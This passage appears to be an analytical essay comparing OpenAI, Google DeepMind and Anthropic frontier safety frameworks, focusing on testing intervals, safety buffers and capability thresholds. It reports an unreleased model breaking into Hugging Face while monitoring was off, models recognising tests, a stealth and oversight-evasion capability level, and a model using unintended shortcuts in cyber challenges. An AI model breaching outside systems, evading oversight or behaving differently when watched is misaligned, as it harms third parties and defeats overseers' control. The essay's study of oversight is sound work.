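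Early reviewers also considered where the risk thresholds should be set. Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that testers cannot find everything that internet users will find after release, so the thresholds have to allow for what others will add. An early summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, suggested that the thresholds might be so high that they are a "fatal flaw". If that is right, OpenAI could detect every threshold crossing promptly and still act too late.

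### What replaced the doubling rule in 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of the policy, has no compute trigger. Its change log lists twelve changes, and the end of the doubling rule is not among them. The new version applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't already address. OpenAI gives four examples:

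- every frontier model that it plans to release externally;
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use it;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights;
- a minor update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

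Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls Scalable Evaluations, on every covered model. Each test measures a proxy for the dangerous capability and has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the real threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, which can recommend treating the threshold as crossed, recommend no further action, or ask for a deep dive. Deep dives are slower and more expensive than the automated tests. They may include attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies, and evaluations by outside organisations.

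OpenAI designed the indicative thresholds to show that a model may have reached the danger level, not to give warning well before it. It wanted tests with both high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few misses), whereas a safety buffer gives up some precision to raise the alarm earlier. In version 2, OpenAI does allow for tests underestimating a model's capabilities, since it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, but it doesn't say how large the allowance is.

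The biggest change for catching jumps is the rule about which checkpoints, or copies of a model saved partway through training, OpenAI must test. Under the beta, it was to test checkpoints periodically during training. Under version 2, it selects one for testing only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Otherwise, it has to test only the finished model. In a run that ends with a sixfold gain, the beta would have required tests at twofold and fourfold, while version 2, without such a warning, requires none until the run ends.

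OpenAI said it made the change because its development process had become faster. Advances in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could produce new capabilities with less training than before, so the company was releasing better models more often. Tests that take weeks of expert time are too slow for that pace, but automated tests can run on every release, and occasional deep dives can check that they still measure the right thing.

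This argument has some merit, because a rule based on compute may miss the most important gains if capability no longer depends mainly on the size of the training run. Frequent releases also keep each step small. One of OpenAI's definitions in version 2 implies that the step from its o1 model to o3 took about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. At ninefold yearly growth, effective compute rises about 2.3-fold in 20 weeks, so testing every generation would have been nearly as frequent as testing at every doubling. But that frequency depends entirely on OpenAI continuing to release models at the same pace. Version 2 does not require a test if the company skips a generation or trains a much larger model, unless it foresees the danger.

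Critics mostly wrote about other parts of the document. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, because version 2 left persuasion to OpenAI's usage policies and misuse investigations. (Harmful manipulation reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate compliance document.) *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that a company needs to track risks long before they become problems. This objection is serious for capability jumps because in an area without a threshold, a model can improve by any amount without triggering a response under the framework.

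Another review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new structure more sensible and praised the attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it raised concerns about the thresholds, especially in cybersecurity, and noted that the sections on safeguards didn't state how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. Version 2 also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival.

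### Whether High can warn of Critical

OpenAI removed the low and medium levels in Version 2 because it had not used them in its decisions. Only High and Critical remain, so a model already needs safeguards when it reaches the first formal threshold. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, but it gives no score or date for starting. High could still serve as the warning for Critical if the two are far enough apart.

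| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningfully helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
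| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineering assistant, compared with 2024 | Surpasses human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months |

In cybersecurity, High and Critical are steps on roughly the same scale, from attacking reasonably defended targets to attacking the best defended ones. A model would normally reach High first, so High can serve as a warning of Critical. But OpenAI does not estimate the distance between them in compute, time or test scores. Each level can also be met in more than one way, and a model could meet these alternatives in different orders.

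Biology is a worse case, because High covers helping novices with known threats, while Critical covers helping experts develop new ones. A model specialised in biological design might be very useful to an expert but too hard for a novice to use. The beta partly covered this possibility, because its high level included enabling an expert to develop a new threat of any strength. OpenAI explained that a weak new threat was a leading indicator of catastrophic ones. Version 2 dropped that part of the definition, which had provided the most direct warning of Critical.

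For self-improvement, OpenAI treats High as an earlier milestone, by which it must have made significant progress on the safety and security investments that Critical will require. Recognising Critical is difficult. OpenAI calls the superhuman research scientist a leading indicator and the faster pace a lagging one. At the faster pace, a new generation would take about four weeks, so if "several months" means three, the company would have built about three new generations before the lagging indicator confirmed that it had reached Critical. Each generation might be a considerable jump.

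The gap between the levels also has to leave time to specify safeguards. OpenAI had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and promised to halt development of such a model until it had. It expected to update the framework before any model got that far. But on September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It was still using the 2025 framework, and described the additional safeguards in the same announcement.

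By December 2025, OpenAI had begun to assume that new models could reach High instead of waiting for tests to establish it, according to Coulton (2025) in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*. This makes an accurate warning of High largely unnecessary, because the company prepares the safeguards before it has the test result. The assumption does not show how far a model still is from Critical.

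### The breach of 2026 and the announced rewrite

In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring had not been running on the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The failure was in monitoring, not in the framework's capability tests, but it is direct evidence about the forecasts that version 2 depends on. If a company uses its own estimate of a model's ability to decide how closely to watch it, it gives the least attention to the models it underestimates most. The old rule required tests at every doubling, whether or not the company expected trouble.

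OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would rewrite the framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, which draws on Pachocki's interview with Axios, attributes this to models approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. In its own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes the plan more mildly, as evolving the framework to cover training as well as deployment. The post also describes changes that OpenAI had already made.

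The most important was continuous monitoring during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

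This monitoring could reveal some jumps in about an hour instead of at the next release. A model that breaks out of its test environment has demonstrated a hacking capability, whatever its last evaluation showed. But the thresholds concern what a model could do, and monitoring detects only the capabilities it uses. A model with a new ability to help design pathogens would probably never use it while learning to fix software, so periodic tests are still needed for capabilities that don't appear during training.

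OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it trained and tested smaller ones, a return to something like an evaluation interval. It did not say how much smaller these runs were, so outsiders cannot calculate the jump from the last of them to the full run.

### Safety cases before training continues

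OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", since new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice.

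A safety case would move the decision from the end of a training run to before or during it. Under version 2, a developer can train first and discover a large jump in the pre-deployment tests. With a safety case, it would have to argue in advance that its containment and monitoring could handle whatever the run produced. The argument might hold even if the capability forecast were wrong, provided the safeguards were strong enough for a much better model than expected. Such safeguards would be a kind of buffer, measured by their strength instead of by the distance to a threshold.

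The size of the jump this could absorb depends on details that OpenAI has not fixed, such as how often a developer must renew the case during a long run. A case that covers an entire run would still allow any capability gain within it. The initial guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not the internal or external use of models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set levels at which this would block further progress. A model that behaves differently when tested could appear to have a larger safety buffer than it has.

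OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes in more detail what the company does at each stage. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff begin to use them, and adds protections against misuse for external release. These measures protect against harm earlier than version 2's release tests do, but they are tied to a model's progress toward release, so they don't limit how much it may improve within a stage.

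### A return to measuring growth

A few days later, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed a measure that could support such a limit. He argued for comparing models across companies by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the cross-entropy loss that Anthropic had suggested using in 2023. On OpenAI's main dataset, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's latest models are below 0.8. He suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

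Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes a METR employee who thought it better than counting compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity reflects those efficiency gains whether people or AI systems produce them.

Its main weakness is that it measures only pretraining. Mint's *Explained* reports that one of the problems Pachocki himself listed is that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. A perplexity limit alone would miss these gains, which OpenAI had cited in 2025 as a reason for more frequent tests.

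Pachocki also warned that perplexity has an unknown floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and that smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that floor. Suppose the floor were 0.6, and the loss above it fell with the fourth root of effective compute. Going from 0.9 to 0.8 would then take about a fivefold rise in effective compute (1.5 to the fourth power), and going from 0.8 to 0.7 a sixteenfold rise (2 to the fourth power). If a rule called for a test at every drop of 0.1, the tests would seem evenly spaced, but the jump in effective compute between them would more than triple.

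A smooth measure also does not show where danger begins. According to Pachocki, it was not at all clear beforehand that the recent capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics would appear at the perplexity levels where they did. An agreed limit could therefore be set in the wrong place, and so could Anthropic's sixfold buffer.

On November 30, OpenAI endorsed a series of capability thresholds in *People must remain in control of the future*. The thresholds would be based on perplexity and other evaluations, and proof of adequate safeguards would be required before anyone passed each one. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. It did not propose a value for that threshold or how far above it the next should be.

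## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, with a sixfold interval and early warning tests

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024, five months after OpenAI's beta. Like Anthropic, it gave figures for both the evaluation interval and the safety buffer, setting both at sixfold. It dropped these figures less than nine months later. Since February 2025 Google has relied on "alert thresholds", but it does not publish how far these are below the danger level. Several Gemini models have crossed these thresholds, which gives some evidence of how the buffer works in practice.

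### A sixfold interval inside a sixfold buffer

Under version 1.0, Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It wanted to test often enough to have notice before a model reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), its term for a capability threshold (Google DeepMind, 2024). According to a footnote in the framework, Google would build in a buffer by designing its early warning evaluations so that it was confident a model would pass them before coming within a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a CCL.

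The interval and the minimum buffer are therefore equal. Anthropic's fourfold interval inside a sixfold buffer left room for a model to grow 1.5-fold while the tests ran, but Google's sixfold interval leaves no room for growth (6/6 = 1). In the worst case, a model just under the warning level at one test has almost reached the CCL by the next. In the earlier example, a 90-day training run ends at twelve times the effective compute of the last tested model. If that model was just short of the warning level, Google's rule triggers a test on day 45, and the new model reaches the CCL the same day.

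Most cases would be better than this. As before, if the warning level is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests, at least 2.4-fold growth remains half the time when the test begins. Google had also promised a minimum buffer, whereas Anthropic had only set a target. If Google's estimate of the distance between a test and a CCL could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, it would have to aim for a twelvefold buffer to be confident of a sixfold one. If the estimate then turned out to be right, the model could double in effective compute during testing. A ninefold buffer would match Anthropic's 1.5-fold room and leave about 22 days for the tests in the 90-day run.

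So the design works only if the tests trigger earlier than the stated minimum, and tests set to trigger that early will produce more false alarms.

The buffer has another gap because Google stated it separately for compute and for fine-tuning, and a model can gain from both at once. Suppose three months of fine-tuning progress is worth a 1.5-fold rise in effective compute. A model whose effective compute grows fivefold between tests, and which gets nearly three months of fine-tuning progress, has advanced almost 7.5-fold, although neither gain alone would have triggered a test. The gap doesn't exist if Google counted better fine-tuning as part of effective compute, but its definition is unclear on this.

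A model that reached one of the seven original CCLs, the first level for machine-learning research, could itself speed up the growth of effective compute. It would reach that level if it could significantly accelerate work at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. On Anthropic's illustrative figures, that tripling would raise the contribution from algorithms from threefold to 27-fold growth a year. Effective compute would then grow 81-fold a year instead of ninefold, and testers would have half as long to finish.

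If a model triggered the warning tests before the safeguards were ready, Google would either pause further development or deployment or add other protocols, such as more precise early warning tests. The framework therefore did not require a pause, even in 2024.

### How the figures disappeared

Google removed the figures from version 2.0, which it published on February 4, 2025. It had aimed to implement the first version by early 2025, so the sixfold rule may never have been fully in force. Google instead said it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly". It used footnotes to explain other changes, such as the removal of autonomy as a separate risk domain, but not this one.

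One provision of version 2.0 directly addresses capability jumps. Google intended to evaluate any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability over earlier ones and, where appropriate, to assess the likelihood of such an increase before and during training. The provision is sensible, but like OpenAI's rule for checkpoints, it depends on somebody suspecting the jump.

This version also renamed the pass mark of the early warning tests the "alert threshold". The tests were still meant to give warning at least one round ahead, but Google no longer gave numbers for the interval or the buffer. If progress made the buffer inadequate, Google might test more often or adjust the threshold. Google also weakened its commitment to pause. Version 1.0 had offered a choice between a hold and additional protocols, but a response plan now "may involve" a hold. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind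 Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an archived copy of the text, internal bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council approve these plans.

In version 3.0, from September 22, 2025, Google replaced "regularly" with the release-based rule described earlier. It also replaced the mention of a hold with a list of conditions under which a model at a CCL would be acceptable for further development or deployment.

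Version 3.0 also removed numbers from the critical capability levels (CCLs). In version 2.0, a model reached the CCL for assisting cyberattacks if it cut the resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. In version 3.0, it had to provide enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The earlier wording was easier to test against, because a tester can estimate the cost of an attack with and without the model. The new wording is closer to what people care about, but applying it requires forecasting how attackers and defenders will behave.

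The change to the research threshold matters more for buffers. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, while version 3.0 covers one that "has been used" to do so. Read literally, the new wording means that a model crosses the threshold only after progress has sped up, so any advance notice has to come from the alert threshold. Google allows itself to base that alert on its own research progress instead of test scores. It reasons that outsiders may work harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model, but are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does.

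### What Google does now

Version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026, was the only version Google published without a press release, according to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google instead described it in a note added to the version 3.0 announcement.

Under this version, Google runs a full "critical capability assessment" before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if its governance body would accept the risk even from a model that had reached a CCL. After each further round of post-training, it typically runs a lighter check for "material capability change", based on the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores. Google fully assesses a later version if it is materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for considering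 the model safe.

In the lighter check, Google compares a new model version with the last one that went through a full assessment, not the last one it released. Earlier versions of the framework did not spell this out. If five updates each improve a model 1.3-fold, each step looks small, but this comparison will show the full 3.7-fold gain.

Google used the lighter check in place of a full one for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. It ran its complete set of weapons-related tests on a similar earlier version of the model, then checked that the final version was not materially more capable and ran only limited additional tests on it. That seems reasonable for two versions a short time apart, but only if general benchmarks would reveal a gain in a specific dangerous capability.

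Because the first full assessment still happens only at release, the alert threshold has to absorb a whole generation's growth. According to the glossary in version 3.1, alert thresholds are "marginally earlier" than CCLs and are meant to allow for a model reaching a CCL before the next assessment. These descriptions are consistent only if models improve marginally between assessments. If "marginally" meant 1.5-fold, effective compute growing ninefold a year would use up the buffer in about 67 days. At the same rate, effective compute would have tripled in the six months between Google's May 2025 update to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card and its report on Gemini 3 Pro.

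Google still says that it "may" test more often or adjust its thresholds if progress speeds up. This wording allows these changes but does not require them, and outsiders cannot tell when they should happen without knowing the size of the buffer.

### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 also introduces Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover lesser dangers than the CCLs. A model reaches a CCL when it could contribute to severe harm and a TCL when the harm could be "significant but not severe". Google has set two:

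- In the CBRN domain, a model reaches the TCL if the help it gives to people with low to medium resources creates a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm.
- For stealth and situational awareness, a model reaches it if Google cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, it could significantly undermine human control. Such a model understands its own circumstances well enough, and can evade basic oversight well enough, to do this.

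The CBRN level could serve as an additional warning, since a model that helps the same people cause severe harm will normally have reached this lower level first. When a model reaches it, Google must assess the remaining risk before releasing the model externally, which is more than OpenAI's old medium level required. But Google gives no estimate of the distance between the two levels, and it has no TCL for cybersecurity, where its models first set off an alert.

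The definition of the stealth TCL is almost identical to that of a CCL from 2025, Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. Google had by then labelled that CCL illustrative and attached no conditions to it, whereas a model that reaches the new TCL gets periodic risk assessments that also cover high-risk use inside the company. Version 3.1 has no successor to Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, the point at which monitoring a model's written reasoning would no longer be enough. The only misalignment thresholds above the TCL are therefore the ones for AI research.

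### The alerts from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) traces the alerts up to that model. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published documents, covers the next model. *Gemini 4 Argon*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the main findings of Google's safety report on the most recent model.

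| Model | Area | Result | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cybersecurity | Alert threshold reached | Confirmed that the model was below the CCL |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cybersecurity and CBRN | Both alert thresholds reached | Could not at first rule out the CBRN CCL, then concluded that the model was below it |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Cybersecurity | Alert threshold reached, 11 of 12 hard challenges solved | Ran a harder set of tests, released the model and continued its safeguards |
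| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cybersecurity | Alert threshold reached, with better results than Gemini 3 Pro | Reported the model below the CCL and continued its safeguards |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Cybersecurity, biology and stealth | Google could not rule out that the model was approaching two CCLs and a TCL | Added safeguards and monitoring, and limited early access |

The CBRN alert of 2025 is the clearest case of a buffer that was too small to be useful. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated May 9, and its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated August 1, twelve weeks later. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not set off a CBRN alert. Deep Think did, and in the same assessment Google could not immediately tell whether the model had also reached the CCL. After further analysis, Google concluded that the model was still below the CCL, so there was a gap, but it was smaller than the uncertainty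 in the tests.

Google's cybersecurity tests show a large jump from the Gemini 2.5 models to Gemini 3 Pro. The tests consist of 50 challenges on the skills an attacker needs, such as finding information about a target or writing an exploit for a known flaw. A model gets between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and solves it if any attempt succeeds. The Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the twelve hardest challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven. It used an unintended shortcut in two of the eleven, but the experts who read the transcripts thought it could probably have solved them properly, and Google counted them.

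Google did not publish the score that triggers an alert, so it is hard to say where the threshold lay on this scale. By Google's account, Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached an alert threshold in cybersecurity, yet the rise from six to eleven took Gemini 3 Pro above the threshold. Google may have set a higher threshold under version 3.0, or the wording may be loose.

Results in other areas were less concerning. On a set of machine-learning research tasks, Gemini 3 Pro improved on its predecessors but remained well below the alert threshold. In a study with 610 participants, it showed no statistically significant improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro in changing people's beliefs and behaviour.

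Gemini 4 Argon, which Google introduced on September 30, 2026, came closer to the critical levels. Google could not rule out that the model, without its safeguards, was approaching the CCLs for cyberattacks and for help with biological weapons, or the stealth TCL. This result is hard to classify because "approaching" is weaker than Google's earlier wording for uncertain cases, that it "cannot rule out" a model's "being at the CCL", and alert thresholds are meant to detect models approaching a CCL. Still, Gemini 3 Pro had been below the CBRN alert threshold eleven months earlier. At ninefold yearly growth, effective compute would rise about 7.5-fold in eleven months, more than the minimum buffer of 2024, though Google tested other models in between.

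The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google, like OpenAI with Astra, restricted access at first. It limited Argon to trusted cybersecurity defenders in its Fairwind programme while it took part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. Google planned to extend access next to paying developers and subscribers, and then more widely. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some components of the work.

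Thezvi notes that Argon is much more likely than earlier models to recognise when it is being tested, and that the effect on the results is unclear. The newsletter also says that Google, like its rivals, increasingly runs many tests and then makes an overall judgment. It thinks this works with a strong safety culture and "utterly fails" without one.

### Whether a moved threshold still limits a jump

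After an alert, version 3.1 allows Google to move the threshold to keep the safety buffer "appropriate", if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still distant from the CCL. This may be the right response to a false alarm, since a threshold that every new model crosses no longer gives any information. The effect on the tolerable jump depends on why Google moves the threshold.

Suppose Google believes that a CCL lies at 120 units and sets the alert at 20, a sixfold buffer. A new model scores 50, and Google raises the alert to 60 because 50 is still well short of 120. The buffer is now twofold. If models can still grow sixfold between tests, a model that scores just under 60 could be followed by one that scores almost 360, three times the CCL. To keep the old protection, Google would have to test at every twofold rise. If new evidence instead put the CCL at 360, an alert at 60 would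 give the same sixfold buffer as the original alert. Raising the alert by some factor preserves the protection if the CCL turns out to be higher by the same factor, or if Google divides the testing interval by that factor.

Deep Think crossed the CBRN threshold in August 2025, Google redefined the CCL in September, and in November Gemini 3 Pro was below the new alert threshold. The difference came from the new threshold, which Google described as better calibrated to real-world harm. Google DeepMind (2025) had said that it sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on a set of laboratory questions, with a notable gain over Deep Think in planning DNA cloning, and about the same on a virology troubleshooting test.

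Google had some independent evidence for the change. In tests by experts, Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time and gave few details that a novice could act on. Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which some novices did laboratory work with the help of AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had only the internet. A trial like this can show that a danger level is farther away than test scores suggest, which would justify moving the alert. But Google published neither the old alert threshold nor the new one, so outsiders cannot check whether it moved the threshold further than the evidence supports.

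Without such evidence, repeatedly raising the threshold would remove the limit. If a company sets each new threshold a little above its latest model's level, an alert shows only that the next model is better than the last.

In cybersecurity, Google kept the alert on and made a harder test. It had expected models to outgrow the original challenges, and had worked with an outside partner on 13 new ones that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish, which Google took as confirmation that the model was below the CCL. This is better evidence than a moved pass mark, because the new test is closer to the danger. But 13 challenges is a small sample. If they were randomly selected from a large pool of similar attacks, the result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a model that could complete up to about 21% of the pool.

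A test that counts only complete attacks may also give very little warning. Suppose a model gets ten attempts at a four-stage attack and has the same chance of success at each stage. If that chance is 20%, the model has about a 2% chance of completing the attack at least once. At 40% this rises to 23%, and at 60% to 75%. A model could go from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding within one generation. Counting how many stages a model completes would show its progress earlier, but Google reported only the end-to-end result for Gemini 3 Pro.

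## Anthropic's 2024 revision, with a longer interval and no numerical buffer

Anthropic dropped its numerical safety buffer almost four months before Google did. Version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on October 15, 2024, kept the fourfold interval but raised the time limit from three months to six. It also replaced the target of a sixfold buffer with a requirement that Anthropic argue in writing that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. Unlike Google, Anthropic explained its changes. It also disclosed where it had fallen short of the old rules.

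| | 2023 policy | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that triggers a full test | 4× in effective compute | 4× in effective compute, measured in risk-relevant fields |
| Time limit | Three months | Six months |
| Safety buffer | 6× in effective compute | "Sufficiently far" below the threshold |
| Effort to bring out capabilities | Up to 1% of the training cost | As much as a realistic attacker could make |
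| Evidence | Tests with preset pass marks | A written case based on all the evidence |

### A quick check and a full assessment

Anthropic divided its testing into two stages. Staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a full assessment, meaning that its effective compute had risen fourfold or that six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and tools had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time. Otherwise the company did not have to test the model further.

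Small capability gains added up, as in Google's lighter check, because staff compared each model with the last one they had fully assessed. The new rule covered both new and existing models, whereas Anthropic had applied the old three-month rule only to its best existing model.

The quick check had to be accurate because it determined whether the slow, expensive tests happened. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science. It called this an open research question and said it might switch to another measure. If the measure read 20% too low, a model's effective compute would grow fivefold before the model got a full test.

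In the full assessment, staff had to identify the most likely ways someone could cause a catastrophe with the model, and argue that they had not missed a substantial one. They had to show that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that it had not failed because of faults in the tests. Their elicitation had to match what a realistic attacker could do. They also forecast how the results might change by the next round. Anthropic wanted to finish the assessment and decide what to do within about a month of the model becoming "notably more capable".

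Staff presented the evidence in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether it was convincing. If it wasn't, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Weak evidence was therefore supposed to lead to stronger safeguards under version 2.0, whereas under the 2023 policy a test that missed a capability produced no warning and training continued. Anthropic expected that it might apply stronger safeguards for a long period to models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold, because it could not rule out the risk.

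If applied strictly, this rule turns uncertainty into a buffer, because worse tests make the safeguards start earlier. Suppose staff think a threshold is at 100 units but can only be confident that it lies between 50 and 200. Once a model reaches 50, they can no longer show that it is below the threshold, so the safeguards start at half their best guess.

The rule's strictness depends on two executives of a company that earns money by releasing models. Some readers on LessWrong objected that the new trigger was a judgment made inside the company, whereas the old one had at least been a test result, such as success on half the autonomy tasks. Others replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the executives could only approve or reject a case that staff had already made. Both points seem right. Anthropic had always relied heavily on judgment, but in 2023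 an outsider could at least compare a published score with a published pass mark.

### How far is far enough

Anthropic could keep a model on the existing safeguards only if it showed that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It counted a technique as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. The company left room for these techniques because a customer might fine-tune the model through Anthropic's products, or someone might steal the model and improve it over the following months.

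This addressed a gap in the 2023 policy, under which testers had to consider only the best techniques known at the time. But the headroom was hard to size because, as Anthropic admitted, estimating the effect of future techniques was "very difficult". Elsewhere in the policy, it informally estimated that post-training enhancements were equivalent to a threefold rise in effective compute each year. At that rate, they would raise effective compute 1.7-fold in six months, so a model would have to be at least that far below a threshold to stay under it until the next scheduled test.

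The headroom covers improvements to the model just tested, but a successor trained with much more compute could be far more capable. Anthropic relied partly on forecasts to account for the successor. Staff estimated how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve, and how the model would score on the same tasks at the next round. These estimates were informal, and Anthropic hoped to make them reliable enough for judgments about risk.

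The officer could also shorten the interval. If a model was barely below a threshold, he could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stronger safeguards were ready. Suppose a model would reach the threshold at twice its effective compute, and the next model's effective compute will grow 1.2-fold while staff test it. The officer would have to order the next test before effective compute rose about 1.7-fold (2/1.2).

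An interval that shrinks as models approach a threshold is better than a fixed one, because it reserves the most frequent testing for when it is needed. But the officer did not have to shorten the interval, and to decide well he would need to know whether the model was a factor of two or a factor of five below the threshold.

Once a model needed the ASL-3 security measures, Anthropic could not train any model with equal or greater effective compute until those measures were in place.

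### The margin the procedure still needs

A model can grow almost fourfold before a full assessment, and it can keep growing during the tests. At the ninefold yearly growth in the example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a month of testing allows about 1.2-fold more growth (the twelfth root of nine), so the last fully assessed model must have been at least 4.8-fold below the threshold (4 × 1.2) for the company to catch its successor in time. The old sixfold buffer would have covered this with 1.25-fold to spare, but Version 2.0 does not include a numerical buffer.

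Anthropic also treated the month as a goal rather than a deadline, writing that the assessment should "ideally" finish in about that time. The table shows how the required margin depends on the pace of progress and the length of the tests.

| Growth in effective compute | Margin needed if testing takes one month | Margin needed if testing takes two months |
|---|---|---|
| 9× a year | 4.8× | 5.8× |
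| 12× a year | 4.9× | 6.1× |
| 81× a year | 5.8× | 8.3× |

A single large run can require a bigger margin. In the earlier example of a 90-day run that ends at twelvefold, the model reaches fourfold on day 30. If training continues through a month of tests, it reaches eightfold on day 60. The company would need an eightfold margin unless it stopped the run during the tests.

### What went wrong under the old schedule

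In Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company described its first review of how well it had followed its own rules. It had found a small number of lapses and judged that all of them posed minimal risk. Anthropic gave more detail on its page of policy updates, which lists four:

- It finished its most recent round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
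- It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy, which the old wording may have required.
- Some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques.
- Its evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

The three-day delay in the evaluation was trivial in itself. Even if effective compute grew 35-fold a year, it would rise only about 3% in that time, and Anthropic said the staff had used the extra days to improve their tests. Anthropic still responded by adding three months to the limit, which it said would prevent rushed, lower-quality elicitation.

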